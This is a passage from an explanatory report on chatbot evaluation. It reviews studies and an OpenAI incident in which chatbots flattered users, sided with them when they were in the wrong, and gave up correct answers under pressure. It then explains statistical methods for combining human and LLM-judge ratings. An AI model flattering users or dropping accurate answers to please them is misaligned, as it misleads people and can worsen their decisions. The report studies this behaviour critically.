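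Two further experiments, with 1,605 people and imagined conflicts, gave similar results. People rated the approving answers up to 15% higher, although the researchers had chosen stories in which Reddit readers had blamed the narrator. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had read the critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one.

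These experiments compare approval with disapproval but don't include a neutral chatbot, so they don't show whether people like flattery or merely dislike criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral version was hard to design because people often took neutral answers as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants also gave their reasons, which a vote alone would not have shown. People who chose the flattering chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to mention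 useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often mentioned objective advice.

People don't always recognise flattery. In an earlier version of the *Science* study, published by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) under the same title, participants called the approving chatbot objective, fair or honest about as often as the critical one. Warning people may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but didn't protect them from its effects. Users who do notice flattery don't all object to it. In online discussions collected in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some people wrote that ChatGPT's constant agreement made its feedback worthless, while others found the support helpful.

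### More flattery, no more approval

If people simply enjoyed flattery, they should rate stronger flattery higher. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They gave the first no special instructions and told the second to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the third to be gently supportive, and the fourth to agree even when the user was wrong.

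They first asked each version factual questions and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed three political questions (stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the versions, then rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version |
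|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Gently supportive | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Always agreeing | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People were least satisfied with the version that best held on to correct answers, and they also found it less respectful. But they rated the two flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already agreeable, which may be why more flattery didn't raise ratings. On a test about research opinions, for instance, it sided with the user 71.7% of the time, while a neutral model would do so about half the time.

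The researchers call the result an "accuracy-approval gap", but the people who gave the ratings never saw the factual questions. They were discussing matters of opinion, which have no correct answer. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version's disagreement or just its tone, since the instructions changed both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, only that a developer who chose among these versions by satisfaction alone would reject the one that best resists pressure.

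In a second study, 198 people each wrote two emails with feedback from one of the versions. An automated judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the drafts before and after the feedback. Scores rose slightly in all four groups, with no clear difference between them. The tasks were simple, so harder ones might have shown a difference.

Flattery combines several kinds of behaviour. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring it, developed from the ratings of 877 people who read other people's conversations with chatbots. The ratings separated into three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive praise or eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers viewed excited chatbots favourably and obsequious ones unfavourably, and had mixed views of uncritical agreement. A chatbot that agrees warmly without obvious praise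 may therefore avoid the unfavourable reaction that would reveal its flattery. People who receive the praise themselves may mind it less than these observers did.

### Flattery in votes and automated scores

The preference for agreement is weaker in ordinary side-by-side votes than in the experiments, which use chatbots that researchers designed to flatter or criticise. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model rate how strongly each answer supported a claim the user had made, and whether the claim deserved support. Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more supportive answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less supportive one in 19.8%. In the other 51.8%, both answers were equally supportive.

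The difference of 8.6 percentage points isn't all flattery, because a good answer should support a correct claim. For valid factual claims, the difference was 14.2 points. More worryingly, it was 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals or personal relationships. This matches the experiments on personal conflicts, in which people rated approval highly even though others thought they were in the wrong. But the 23.4-point figure may come from few pairs, since the researchers reported results for any group with more than 100 pairs.

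In a second dataset, from paid workers who acted as the user, the difference on such claims was 3.4 points. In a third, from people in five countries, it was −2.3 points, so those raters slightly preferred the less supportive answer. The raters, their instructions and the requests all differed between the datasets, and any of these could explain the contrast.

Automated judges can reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, into grading instructions, then trained a small model on the resulting scores. This model wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played down the same values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values increased wrong agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

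A judge can also help detect flattery if instructed to look for it. Rehani and colleagues had three language models fill in their questionnaire, and the models' scores clearly separated flattering chatbots from critical ones. So the same model might rate a flattering answer highly when asked how supportive it is, but poorly when asked whether it challenged the user's assumptions.

### When users and tests both approve

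In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o after different checks had missed the problem before release. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update on April 24 and 25.

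The new version flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Neither OpenAI's release checks nor its user trial tested for flattery, though good results from both looked like strong support for the update. The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had also served as a reward in training. If training had taught the model to please users at the expense of honesty, that fault would have improved the trial's results. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

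OpenAI doesn't specify whether language models graded the automatic tests, so this may not be a case of users and automated judges agreeing. But the same reasoning applies when they do agree. Suppose people and an automated judge each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time. The more often they make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the answer they chose is better.

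| | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 70% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 30% |
| They disagree | 42% | 0% |
| Right when they agree | 84% | 70% |

Suppose a user and an automated judge each pick the better answer in 70% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs, and when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. If a confident tone or a flattering phrase misleads both of them on the same pairs, they always agree, and the second rating adds nothing to the first. Agreement alone can't reveal a shared weakness, just as it can't between two automated judges. To find one, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on either rater's impression, such as a fact check or a record of what happened after the user took the advice.

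After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to hold back a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good. It also concluded that it should have paid more attention to the expert testers. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from this case how reliable such doubts are.

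## Combining human and automated ratings in one estimate

Developers often want to know the average rating people would give all the answers, but have only a few hundred human ratings and thousands from an automated judge. Averaging the human ratings gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, while the judge's average is precise but may be far from people's. Statistical methods can combine the two sets of ratings by using answers that both have rated to measure how the judge's ratings differ from people's.

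Many teams waste the information in their human ratings. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), researchers usually check that an LLM judge agrees well enough with people on a sample, then discard the human ratings and report only the judge's.

Suppose a judge has rated 10,000 of a chatbot's answers as good or bad. People have rated another 400, chosen at random, and the judge has rated those too. These 400 answers are the calibration sample. If people and the judge had both rated every answer, the results would be:

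| | Judge: good | Judge: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: good | 54% | 6% | 60% |
| People: bad | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Raw agreement is 78% and kappa is 0.52, which many researchers would accept, but the judge's average is ten points too high. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 78% agreement can be up to 22 points too high or too low, because the agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge's overly high and overly low ratings cancel out.

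### Correcting for the judge's error rates

In the table, people call 60 of every 100 answers good. The judge approves 54 of those 60, so its hit rate, *h*, is 0.90. People call the other 40 bad, and the judge rejects 24 of them, so its correct-rejection rate, *c*, is 0.60.

If *g* is the share of answers that people would call good, the judge approves a share *h* of those and a share 1 − *c* of the rest. The total share it approves, *p*, is therefore

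*p* = *g* × *h* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *c*)

Solving for *g* gives

*g* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*h* + *c* − 1) = (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect medical test. It works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning that *h* + *c* is more than 1. It also assumes that the judge has the same hit rate and correct-rejection rate on the calibration sample as on the answers the developer wants to assess.

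The denominator, *h* + *c* − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is the factor by which the judge shrinks real differences. Here *J* is 0.5, so if the share of good answers rises by ten points, the judge's average rises by only five. Dividing by *J* restores the full difference, but it also doubles any error in the numerator.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, apply the correction to automated judges and show how to calculate its uncertainty. The uncertainty has three sources: the judge's average, the correct-rejection rate and the hit rate. With *N* judge ratings, and a calibration sample in which people called *m*₁ answers good and *m*₀ bad, the variance is approximately

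[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1 − *g*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *g*² × *h*(1 − *h*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

In the example, *m*₁ is 240 and *m*₀ is 160. The three terms are 0.000021, 0.000240 and 0.000135, and dividing their sum by 0.25 gives 0.00158. The square root of that is the standard error, about 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 60% ± 8 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 400 human ratings, so another 10,000 judge ratings would hardly narrow the interval.

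The developer could instead ignore the judge and average the 400 human ratings. The variance would then be 0.6 × 0.4 / 400 = 0.0006, and the interval would be 60% ± 5 points. The corrected judge estimate is therefore less precise than the estimate from human ratings alone.

Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction does better than human ratings alone. If people call half the answers good and the judge is equally reliable on good and bad ones, the judge has to be right more than 85% of the time. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

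### Prediction-powered inference

A different method skips the error rates and works with the difference between people's ratings and the judge's. For any set of answers,

average human rating = average judge rating + average of (human rating − judge rating)

The developer knows the average judge rating for the 10,000 answers and can use the calibration sample to estimate the average difference between human and judge ratings. If "good" counts as 1 and "bad" as 0, the human rating minus the judge rating is +1 for the 6% of answers that only people rated good, −1 for the 16% that only the judge rated good, and 0 for the rest. The average difference is 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10, so the estimated average human rating is 70% − 10% = 60%.

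Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how the automated judge errs. Its estimate is right on average even if the judge is very inaccurate, provided the calibration sample is random. But the estimate is less precise if the judge's ratings differ erratically from people's.

The variance of the difference is the average of its square minus the square of its average, 0.22 − 0.01 = 0.21. The judge's ratings also happen to have a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The variance of the estimate is therefore

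0.21 / 10,000 + 0.21 / 400 = 0.000021 + 0.000525 = 0.000546

The variance of the combined estimate is only 9% below the 0.0006 for human ratings alone, so the 10,000 automated ratings add about as much information as 40 more human ratings would.

### Tuning the correction

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved the method by letting the data decide how much to rely on the judge. The formula becomes

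estimate = average human rating in the calibration sample + λ × (judge's average for the 10,000 − judge's average in the calibration sample)

When λ (lambda) is 0, the estimate uses only the human ratings, and when it is 1, the formula is the plain version above.

Suppose the calibration sample happens to contain slightly better answers than usual. People call 62% of them good, and the judge approves 73%, compared with 70% of the 10,000 answers. The judge's ratings suggest that the sample is too favourable, so the human average should be lowered. The plain version subtracts the full three points and gives 59%.

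A three-point rise in the automated judge's approval rate overstates the expected rise in human approval, which is about 1.7 points. People like 54 of every 70 answers that the judge approves (77%) and 6 of every 30 that it rejects (20%), so each rejected answer replaced with an approved one adds only 0.57 liked answers on average.

The best value of λ is this 0.57, reduced slightly because the judge's average for the 10,000 answers is itself an estimate. In general,

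λ = covariance of human and judge ratings / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of judge ratings]

where *n* is the number of human ratings. The covariance is the share of answers that both like minus the share expected by chance, 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.12. So λ is 0.12 / (1.04 × 0.21) = 0.55, and the estimate for the lucky sample is 62% − 0.55 × 3 points, or about 60.4%.

How much tuning helps depends on the correlation between human and judge ratings, ρ (rho). Its square is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, 0.12² / (0.24 × 0.21) = 0.286. The variance is then

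0.0006 × (1 − 0.286 / 1.04) = 0.0006 × 0.725 = 0.000435

This variance is 27% lower than for human ratings alone, so the 400 human ratings are as informative as about 550 would be without a judge (400 / 0.725 ≈ 550).

| Method | 95% interval | Equivalent number of human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, uncorrected | 70% ± 0.9 points | – |
| Human ratings alone | 60% ± 4.8 points | 400 |
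| Error-rate correction | 60% ± 7.8 points | 150 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 60% ± 4.6 points | 440 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 60% ± 4.1 points | 550 |

The uncorrected average has by far the narrowest interval, but the interval doesn't contain the right answer.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds beyond the example. With large random samples and an imperfect judge that does better than chance, the plain version always has a lower variance than the error-rate correction, and for good-or-bad ratings no standard method beats the tuned version.

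They also tested the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as the calibration sample. The intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned version, 35 to 44 with the plain version, and 76 to 96 with the error-rate correction, where the widest interval covered nearly all possible win rates.

When the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, a single λ may not be enough, because the step from 4 to 5 may correspond to a larger change in human ratings than the step from 1 to 2. Chen and colleagues recommend estimating the average human rating separately for each judge score. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than a single λ whenever the steps were unequal.

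### When the human ratings aren't a random sample

Despite its wide intervals, the error-rate correction is useful when the share of good answers in the calibration sample differs from the share in the answers being evaluated. Suppose the developer improves the chatbot so that people would call 70% of its answers good, but keeps the old calibration sample. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, the judge now approves 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 75% of answers. The error-rate correction gives (0.75 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 70%, the right figure. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts the old ten-point difference and gives 65%. The tuned version gives 63% because it starts from the old human average. Lee and colleagues show that, in general, the error-rate correction stays accurate when only the share of good answers changes, while the other methods don't.

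The same property could help with self-selected thumbs ratings. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. If 60% of 10,000 users are satisfied, the developer gets 60 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, so only 23% of the ratings are positive. The judge approves about 54 of the 60 liked answers and 80 of the 200 disliked ones, or about 52% of the rated answers.

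Plain prediction-powered inference then gives 70% + 23% − 52%, or about 41%. The error-rate correction still gives 60%, because it measures the judge's errors separately on liked and disliked answers, so having too many disliked answers doesn't bias the estimate. The interval is about 11 points either way because there are so few thumbs up.

Estimating the judge's error rates from user clicks works only if clicking depends on satisfaction alone. If users are especially likely to click when the chatbot fails in a way the judge can't detect, the judge's correct-rejection rate will be lower among the clicked ratings than across all answers. Asking a random sample of users for a rating is safer, although some of them won't reply.

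### Comparing two chatbots

Reusing one calibration sample for several chatbots reduces the number of human ratings needed, but it assumes that the judge has the same error rates for each chatbot. That assumption fails if the judge scores tidy formatting higher and some chatbots write tidier answers than others. Suppose people also rate 60% of a second chatbot's answers as good, but its answers are tidier, so the judge approves 95% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. The judge then approves 77% of the second chatbot's answers, which puts it seven points ahead of the first before any correction. Correcting with the first chatbot's error rates gives (0.77 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 74%, which increases the false lead to 14 points.

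*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found errors of this kind with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions with known solutions, and two judges marked their answers. In mathematics, each judge was about equally reliable for both models. In biology, one judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, and the other judge's was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma. One comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

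The lower *J* is, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch. In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction was further from the truth than the judge's raw scores when *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. Fiedler advises developers to report *J* for each model, with its uncertainty, before relying on a shared correction. That requires human ratings for every model, which removes much of the benefit of sharing, at least until the developer has shown that the judge treats those models alike. A small sample can miss a real difference in *J*, so finding no clear difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

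When a developer compares two chatbots, prediction-powered inference prevents an automated judge's bias towards one chatbot's style from creating a false lead, provided each chatbot has its own random calibration sample. The developer must then pay for two sets of human ratings.

### How many human ratings a judge can save

In the example, collecting more judge ratings would hardly improve the estimate. Even with an unlimited number, the tuned method would make the 400 human ratings equivalent to at most 400 / (1 − ρ²) = 560, about ten more than with 10,000 judge ratings.

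Kim uses the same relationship to plan how many human ratings to collect. To match the precision of 400 human ratings, a developer with this judge needs at least 400 × (1 − 0.286), or about 286, human ratings, however many answers the judge rates. With 10,000 judge ratings, the developer needs 289. A judge with a higher ρ² reduces the number further. If ρ² is 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings are as precise as 200 human ratings alone. The developer has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, they will collect too few human ratings.

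Collecting more of the human ratings where the judge is least reliable saves a little more. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for half the answers and 0.3 for the other half. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings then takes 94, with 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. By Kim's formula, it would take about 101 if they were spread evenly. The saving over an even spread reached 12.9% in the most favourable case Kim tried, but barely exceeded 2% when the judge's reliability varied only moderately.

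Dorner and colleagues prove that the limit of 1 / (1 − ρ²) applies to every unbiased method that combines good-or-bad ratings from a judge with a random sample of human ones. They also prove the result in the paper's subtitle, *LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data*. If the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the share of answers that people call good, ρ² is at most one-half, so adding the judge's ratings helps no more than doubling the number of human ratings would.

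Suppose people call 90% of a strong chatbot's answers good, and the automated judge agrees with them on 90% of all answers. The judge's mistakes are then as common as bad answers. In the best case, the judge rejects every bad answer and an equal number of good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. In this case ρ², the squared correlation between the human and automated ratings, is 0.44, and each human rating combined with the judge's ratings gives as much information as 1.8 human ratings alone.

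Dorner and colleagues consider this typical at the frontier, where a new model may be better than any available judge. The condition is most plausible when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot can increase the value of human ratings up to fourfold. The judge in the main example doesn't meet the condition for the factor of two, because its agreement rate (78%) is higher than the share of good answers (60%), but the correlation still limits the gain to a factor of 1.4.

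The condition also doesn't fit side-by-side votes between equally good chatbots. Each chatbot wins half the votes, so any judge that does better than guessing exceeds the threshold. The correlation again determines the gain. If the judge also picks each chatbot half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

| Judge agrees with voters on | Most that 1,000 human votes can be worth |
|---|---|
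| 60% of pairs | 1,040 |
| 70% | 1,190 |
| 80% | 1,560 |
| 90% | 2,780 |

A judge would have to match more than 85% of votes to double the votes' value. The judges that Han and Kim tested on close Arena contests matched 54% to 70%. The error rates that Chen and colleagues measured on their three Arena contests imply that 1,000 votes combined with a judge's ratings would be worth about 1,020 to 1,280 votes alone, though these figures are rough because each calibration sample had fewer than 50 votes.

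In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain stayed below a factor of two except when a strong judge assessed a much weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat. They prove that the factor-of-two limit also holds for probabilities under a similar condition, but their proof covers only prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased method.

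Researchers have since looked for gains outside these conditions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds assumptions about the judge's error rates into the estimate. This adds a small bias but lowers the variance when human ratings are scarce. The limit on unbiased methods therefore doesn't apply, but the estimate depends on the assumptions being right. A developer can also choose tasks that are easier to judge than to perform, or train a specialised judge. Both raise the correlation, though the limit still applies.

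### Modelling why the judge differs

The methods so far adjust an average without explaining why the judge and people disagree. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a statistical model called Bridge that tries to explain it. Bridge assumes that every answer, or pair of answers, has a hidden score representing what people think of it. The judge has a score of its own, which depends on the human one and on features such as length:

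judge's score = β × human score + γ₁ × feature 1 + γ₂ × feature 2 + …

β (beta) shows how strongly the judge responds to what people value. Each γ (gamma) shows how much a feature moves the judge away from people. If γ is zero for length, the judge gives length the same credit as people do, even if both like long answers. For side-by-side votes, each feature is the difference between the two answers.

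Nobody can observe the human score, but the judge reveals its own through the probabilities it assigns to each verdict. Fitting the model takes three steps:

1. Find the judge's probability for each verdict, either directly from the language model's output or by asking it 50 times.
2. Convert the probabilities into a score. With two possible verdicts, this is the logarithm of the odds.
3. Find the values of β and γ that best predict the human votes from the judge's score and the features.

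Suppose a judge gives answer B an 80% chance of being better than answer A, so its score is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Suppose also that β is 2, γ for length is −0.5, and B is one unit longer. The human score is then (1.39 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.94, which corresponds to a 72% chance that a person prefers B. If the answers were equally long, the chance would be 67%. Both of Bridge's estimates are below the judge's 80% because β is above 1, but the estimate is higher when B is longer because Bridge corrects for the judge favoring length less than people do.

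The researchers fitted the model to 5,000 Arena votes and six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. They started with 47 features and merged the correlated ones. Only three of the resulting features had a clear effect, each in the same direction for all six judges. The judges gave less credit than voters did for length and for creative or engaging writing, and more for bold text. For GPT-4.1, one standard deviation of extra length lowered the odds of choosing an answer by about 42% relative to what people's preferences implied, while one standard deviation of extra bold text raised them by 28%.

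The result for length is surprising, because researchers often assume that judges overrate long answers and adjust for it. These judges may well have favoured long answers, but voters favoured them more, so penalising length would move the judges' ratings further from voters' ratings. Earlier work had found that a length penalty brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the results differ because that work compared whole chatbots, while theirs compares single answers.

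The γ values describe associations, not causes. Language models scored some of the features, including creativity, and people might have scored them differently. Among technical requests, the researchers found no clear differences between judges and voters, but this sample was smaller, so they could have missed some.

Bridge can also improve a judge's predictions with few human ratings. When fitted to between 20 and 320 ratings without the features, it corrected only the judge's scale and confidence. Its predictions still matched new human ratings better than the judge's raw probabilities did, both on Arena votes and on answers that people had scored from 1 to 5. On Arena, though, an ordinary logistic regression did about as well. Adding features helped further in some cases, but less than correcting the scale.

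Unlike prediction-powered inference, Bridge can predict the human verdict on a single answer. But its predictions may be biased if the model leaves out an important feature or the relationship isn't a straight line. A developer who wants an average can combine the two methods by using Bridge's predictions as the judge ratings in prediction-powered inference. The better the predictions correlate with human ratings, the fewer human ratings the developer needs. If the predictions are poor, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, as Kim explains, because the developer controls which answers people rate.

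### The correction includes people's mistakes

All these methods count any difference from the human rating as an error. In the example, 6% of the answers were ones that people liked and the judge rejected. Suppose half of those contained a confidently stated factual mistake that people missed and the judge caught. The methods would still count them as good answers and treat the judge's rejections as errors. The estimate of 60% would correctly measure what people think, but three of those 60 percentage points would come from wrong answers.

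More human ratings would narrow the interval but wouldn't move it towards the share of correct answers. A better automated judge wouldn't move it either, because even if the judge checked every fact perfectly, the correction would still adjust its average to match that of the less accurate human raters.

The choice of raters for the calibration sample therefore determines whose judgment the result estimates. If the 400 ratings come from observers, the result estimates what observers would think of all the answers, even if the developer wants to know what users think. If specialists check the facts in the same 400 answers, the same formulas estimate the share of all answers that specialists would accept.

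## Using disagreement to decide what to check

The corrections in the previous section adjust a judge's average to match human ratings, so they can't show whether the user or the judge is right about a particular answer. Someone has to check the answer, and few developers can pay experts to check thousands. It makes sense to start with answers on which users and the judge disagree, although a disagreement doesn't always mean that either made a mistake.

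Some disagreements don't affect the decision. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowd workers on 2,885 MultiPref pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs, but their votes ranked the six chatbots in the same order. A developer who needed only that ranking could have ignored those disagreements. Disagreements are more likely to affect longer rankings. Jha estimates that with ten chatbots, switching from one group to the other would change at least one chatbot's rank 86% of the time.

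### Six causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The same rater, or a similar one, often gives a different verdict the next time | Repeat the rating |
| A biased judge | The judge's choices follow position, length or formatting | Swap the order, or remove the feature and keep the content |
| A biased user | Users like confident or flattering answers and miss the errors in them | Ask an expert who has evidence, or check the outcome later |
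| Missing information | Disputes cluster where the user's situation or the chatbot's actions matter | Give the judge the user's goal or the record of tool calls |
| Different criteria | Both sides are consistent, but they value different qualities | Ask both sides about each quality separately |
| Different people | Users disagree with one another, and the judge matches only some of them | Split the votes by user group |

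It makes sense to run the easiest tests first, because they often explain much of the disagreement. In Jha's experiments, three open-weight judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the answers. When Jha changed only the required format of the verdict, one judge agreed with its earlier verdicts just 47% of the time. Human ratings need repeating too, since the two experts who rated each MultiPref pair disagreed half the time.

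*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) describes a more systematic way to test whether people and the judge use different criteria. The researchers list the qualities that distinguish pairs of answers, then fit one statistical model to people's choices and another to the judge's. A quality with a large weight in one model and a small weight in the other is a likely source of disagreement.

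### Users prefer an answer the judge marks wrong

Suppose a washing-machine maker is comparing two versions of its help chatbot. Customers ask about an error code that means a blocked pump, see an answer from each version and vote for the one they prefer. Version A tells them to open the filter and clean it. Version B's longer answer explains how to drain the machine first. An automated judge with access to the manual marks A's answer wrong in 60 conversations, but customers prefer it in 42 of them.

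Chance is an unlikely explanation. If customers had no preference, a result this uneven would occur about three times in 1,000. When the developer runs the judge again, it marks 58 of the 60 answers wrong. Customers chose A equally often whether it appeared on the left or the right.

The developer then looks for information the judge lacks. The judge has only the manual for the standard machine, so the developer adds each customer's model number and the matching manual. The judge now accepts A's answer in 15 of the conversations, because those customers own a newer machine that drains itself.

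A repair technician checks the other 45 answers against the manuals, without seeing the votes or the judge's marks, and finds that 41 are wrong because opening the filter on those machines would pour water onto the floor. A week later, the developer writes to the customers. Of the 25 who reply that they followed A's advice, 17 report a flood.

The judge correctly marked 41 of A's answers as wrong, but it also marked 19 correct ones as wrong, mostly because it lacked the model number. Customers had preferred A for 29 of the 41 wrong answers and 13 of the 19 correct ones, about 70% in each case, so their votes did not reveal the problem. They had seen the draining step in B's answer but had no reason to think it mattered. The developer adds one sentence about draining to A's answer, starts giving the judge the model number, and holds a new vote to check whether customers still prefer the shorter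 answer.

### The judge prefers an answer users call a draw

When only one of the two raters is undecided, it helps to record whether it was the model or the person. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) separates cases where a model and a person chose opposite sides from cases where only one of them chose a side. For most models, the mismatch that occurred most often was the model answering "hard to say" when the person picked a side. Models that judge chatbot answers often pick a side when people are undecided, as the low draw rates in the hotel and restaurant conversations showed.

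Suppose a recipe site compares the old and new versions of its chatbot on 200 requests. Users choose the new version 30 times and the old one 26 times, call 120 pairs ties, and vote "both are bad" on the other 24. The automated judge picks the new version in most of the 144 pairs where users chose neither. The developer first separates the "both are bad" votes from the ties, because those 24 requests need a better answer whichever version the judge picks.

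Next, the developer runs the judge on the 120 ties, showing the two answers in both orders. The judge picks the new version both times in 96 pairs, the old version both times in 10, and a different version each time in the other 14. Position bias therefore explains little of its preference for the new version.

The new version puts headings and bold text in nearly every recipe. The developer removes the formatting from both versions without changing the words and runs the judge again. The judge now picks the new version in 58 pairs and the old one in 40, so the lead has shrunk from 86 pairs to 18. Most of the judge's preference came from the formatting, and the remaining lead could be due to chance.

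The new version's allergen warnings come up often in the judge's explanations. Most users may not care about them, so the developer splits the original votes by user group. Users who have told the site about a food allergy chose the new version 18 times and the old one 4 times, while everyone else chose the new one 12 times and the old one 22 times. The developer found this pattern after looking for one, so it needs to be checked against new votes. If it holds, the developer should keep the warnings but not expect most users to notice an improvement.

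The gap can be even wider with real judges. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, over stories by ordinary models 55.2% of the time. The automated judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. It had agreed strongly with people in an earlier study, but that agreement on older material didn't carry over. The judge also gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, a possible bias that the researchers could test by editing the sentences.

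### Sending uncertain answers to people

No developer can investigate every answer this way. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, devised a procedure that keeps only the verdicts people are likely to agree with:

1. Choose a target, such as 85% agreement with people.
2. Show the judge a few examples of human votes and record the probability it gives each answer of winning. Repeat this with other examples and average the results. The winner's average is the judge's confidence.
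3. Compare the judge with people on about 500 pairs, and find the lowest confidence at which agreement reliably meets the target.
4. Run a cheap judge on the new pairs and accept its verdict wherever its confidence is high enough.
5. Pass the remaining pairs to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, leave the pair undecided.

The third step allows for the possibility that the disagreement rate in the sample is low by chance. Suppose the judge has a confidence of at least 0.9 on 200 of the 500 pairs and disagrees with people on 20 of those, or 10%. The true rate is probably no higher than 13%, which is below the 15% limit, so the developer can try a lower threshold. At 0.8, the judge disagrees with people on 40 of 300 pairs, or 13.3%, but the true rate could be as high as 16%, so the threshold stays at 0.9.

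The researchers tested this on Chatbot Arena votes with three models of the time. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the procedure decided 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the decisions.

The saving depends on how often the developer prompts each judge. With five prompts per pair, the procedure cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every pair. With one prompt, it cost about two-thirds as much as the single GPT-4 run and still decided 61% of pairs, so the extra prompts added little.

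Jung and colleagues' procedure doesn't send undecided pairs to people, but a developer could. One person per pair may not be enough, because people also find these pairs harder. On average, 81.5% of people chose the more popular answer, compared with 90.2% in the decided pairs. If the developer dropped the undecided pairs instead, the remaining set would be easier, so the 85% agreement wouldn't apply to the chatbot's answers as a whole.

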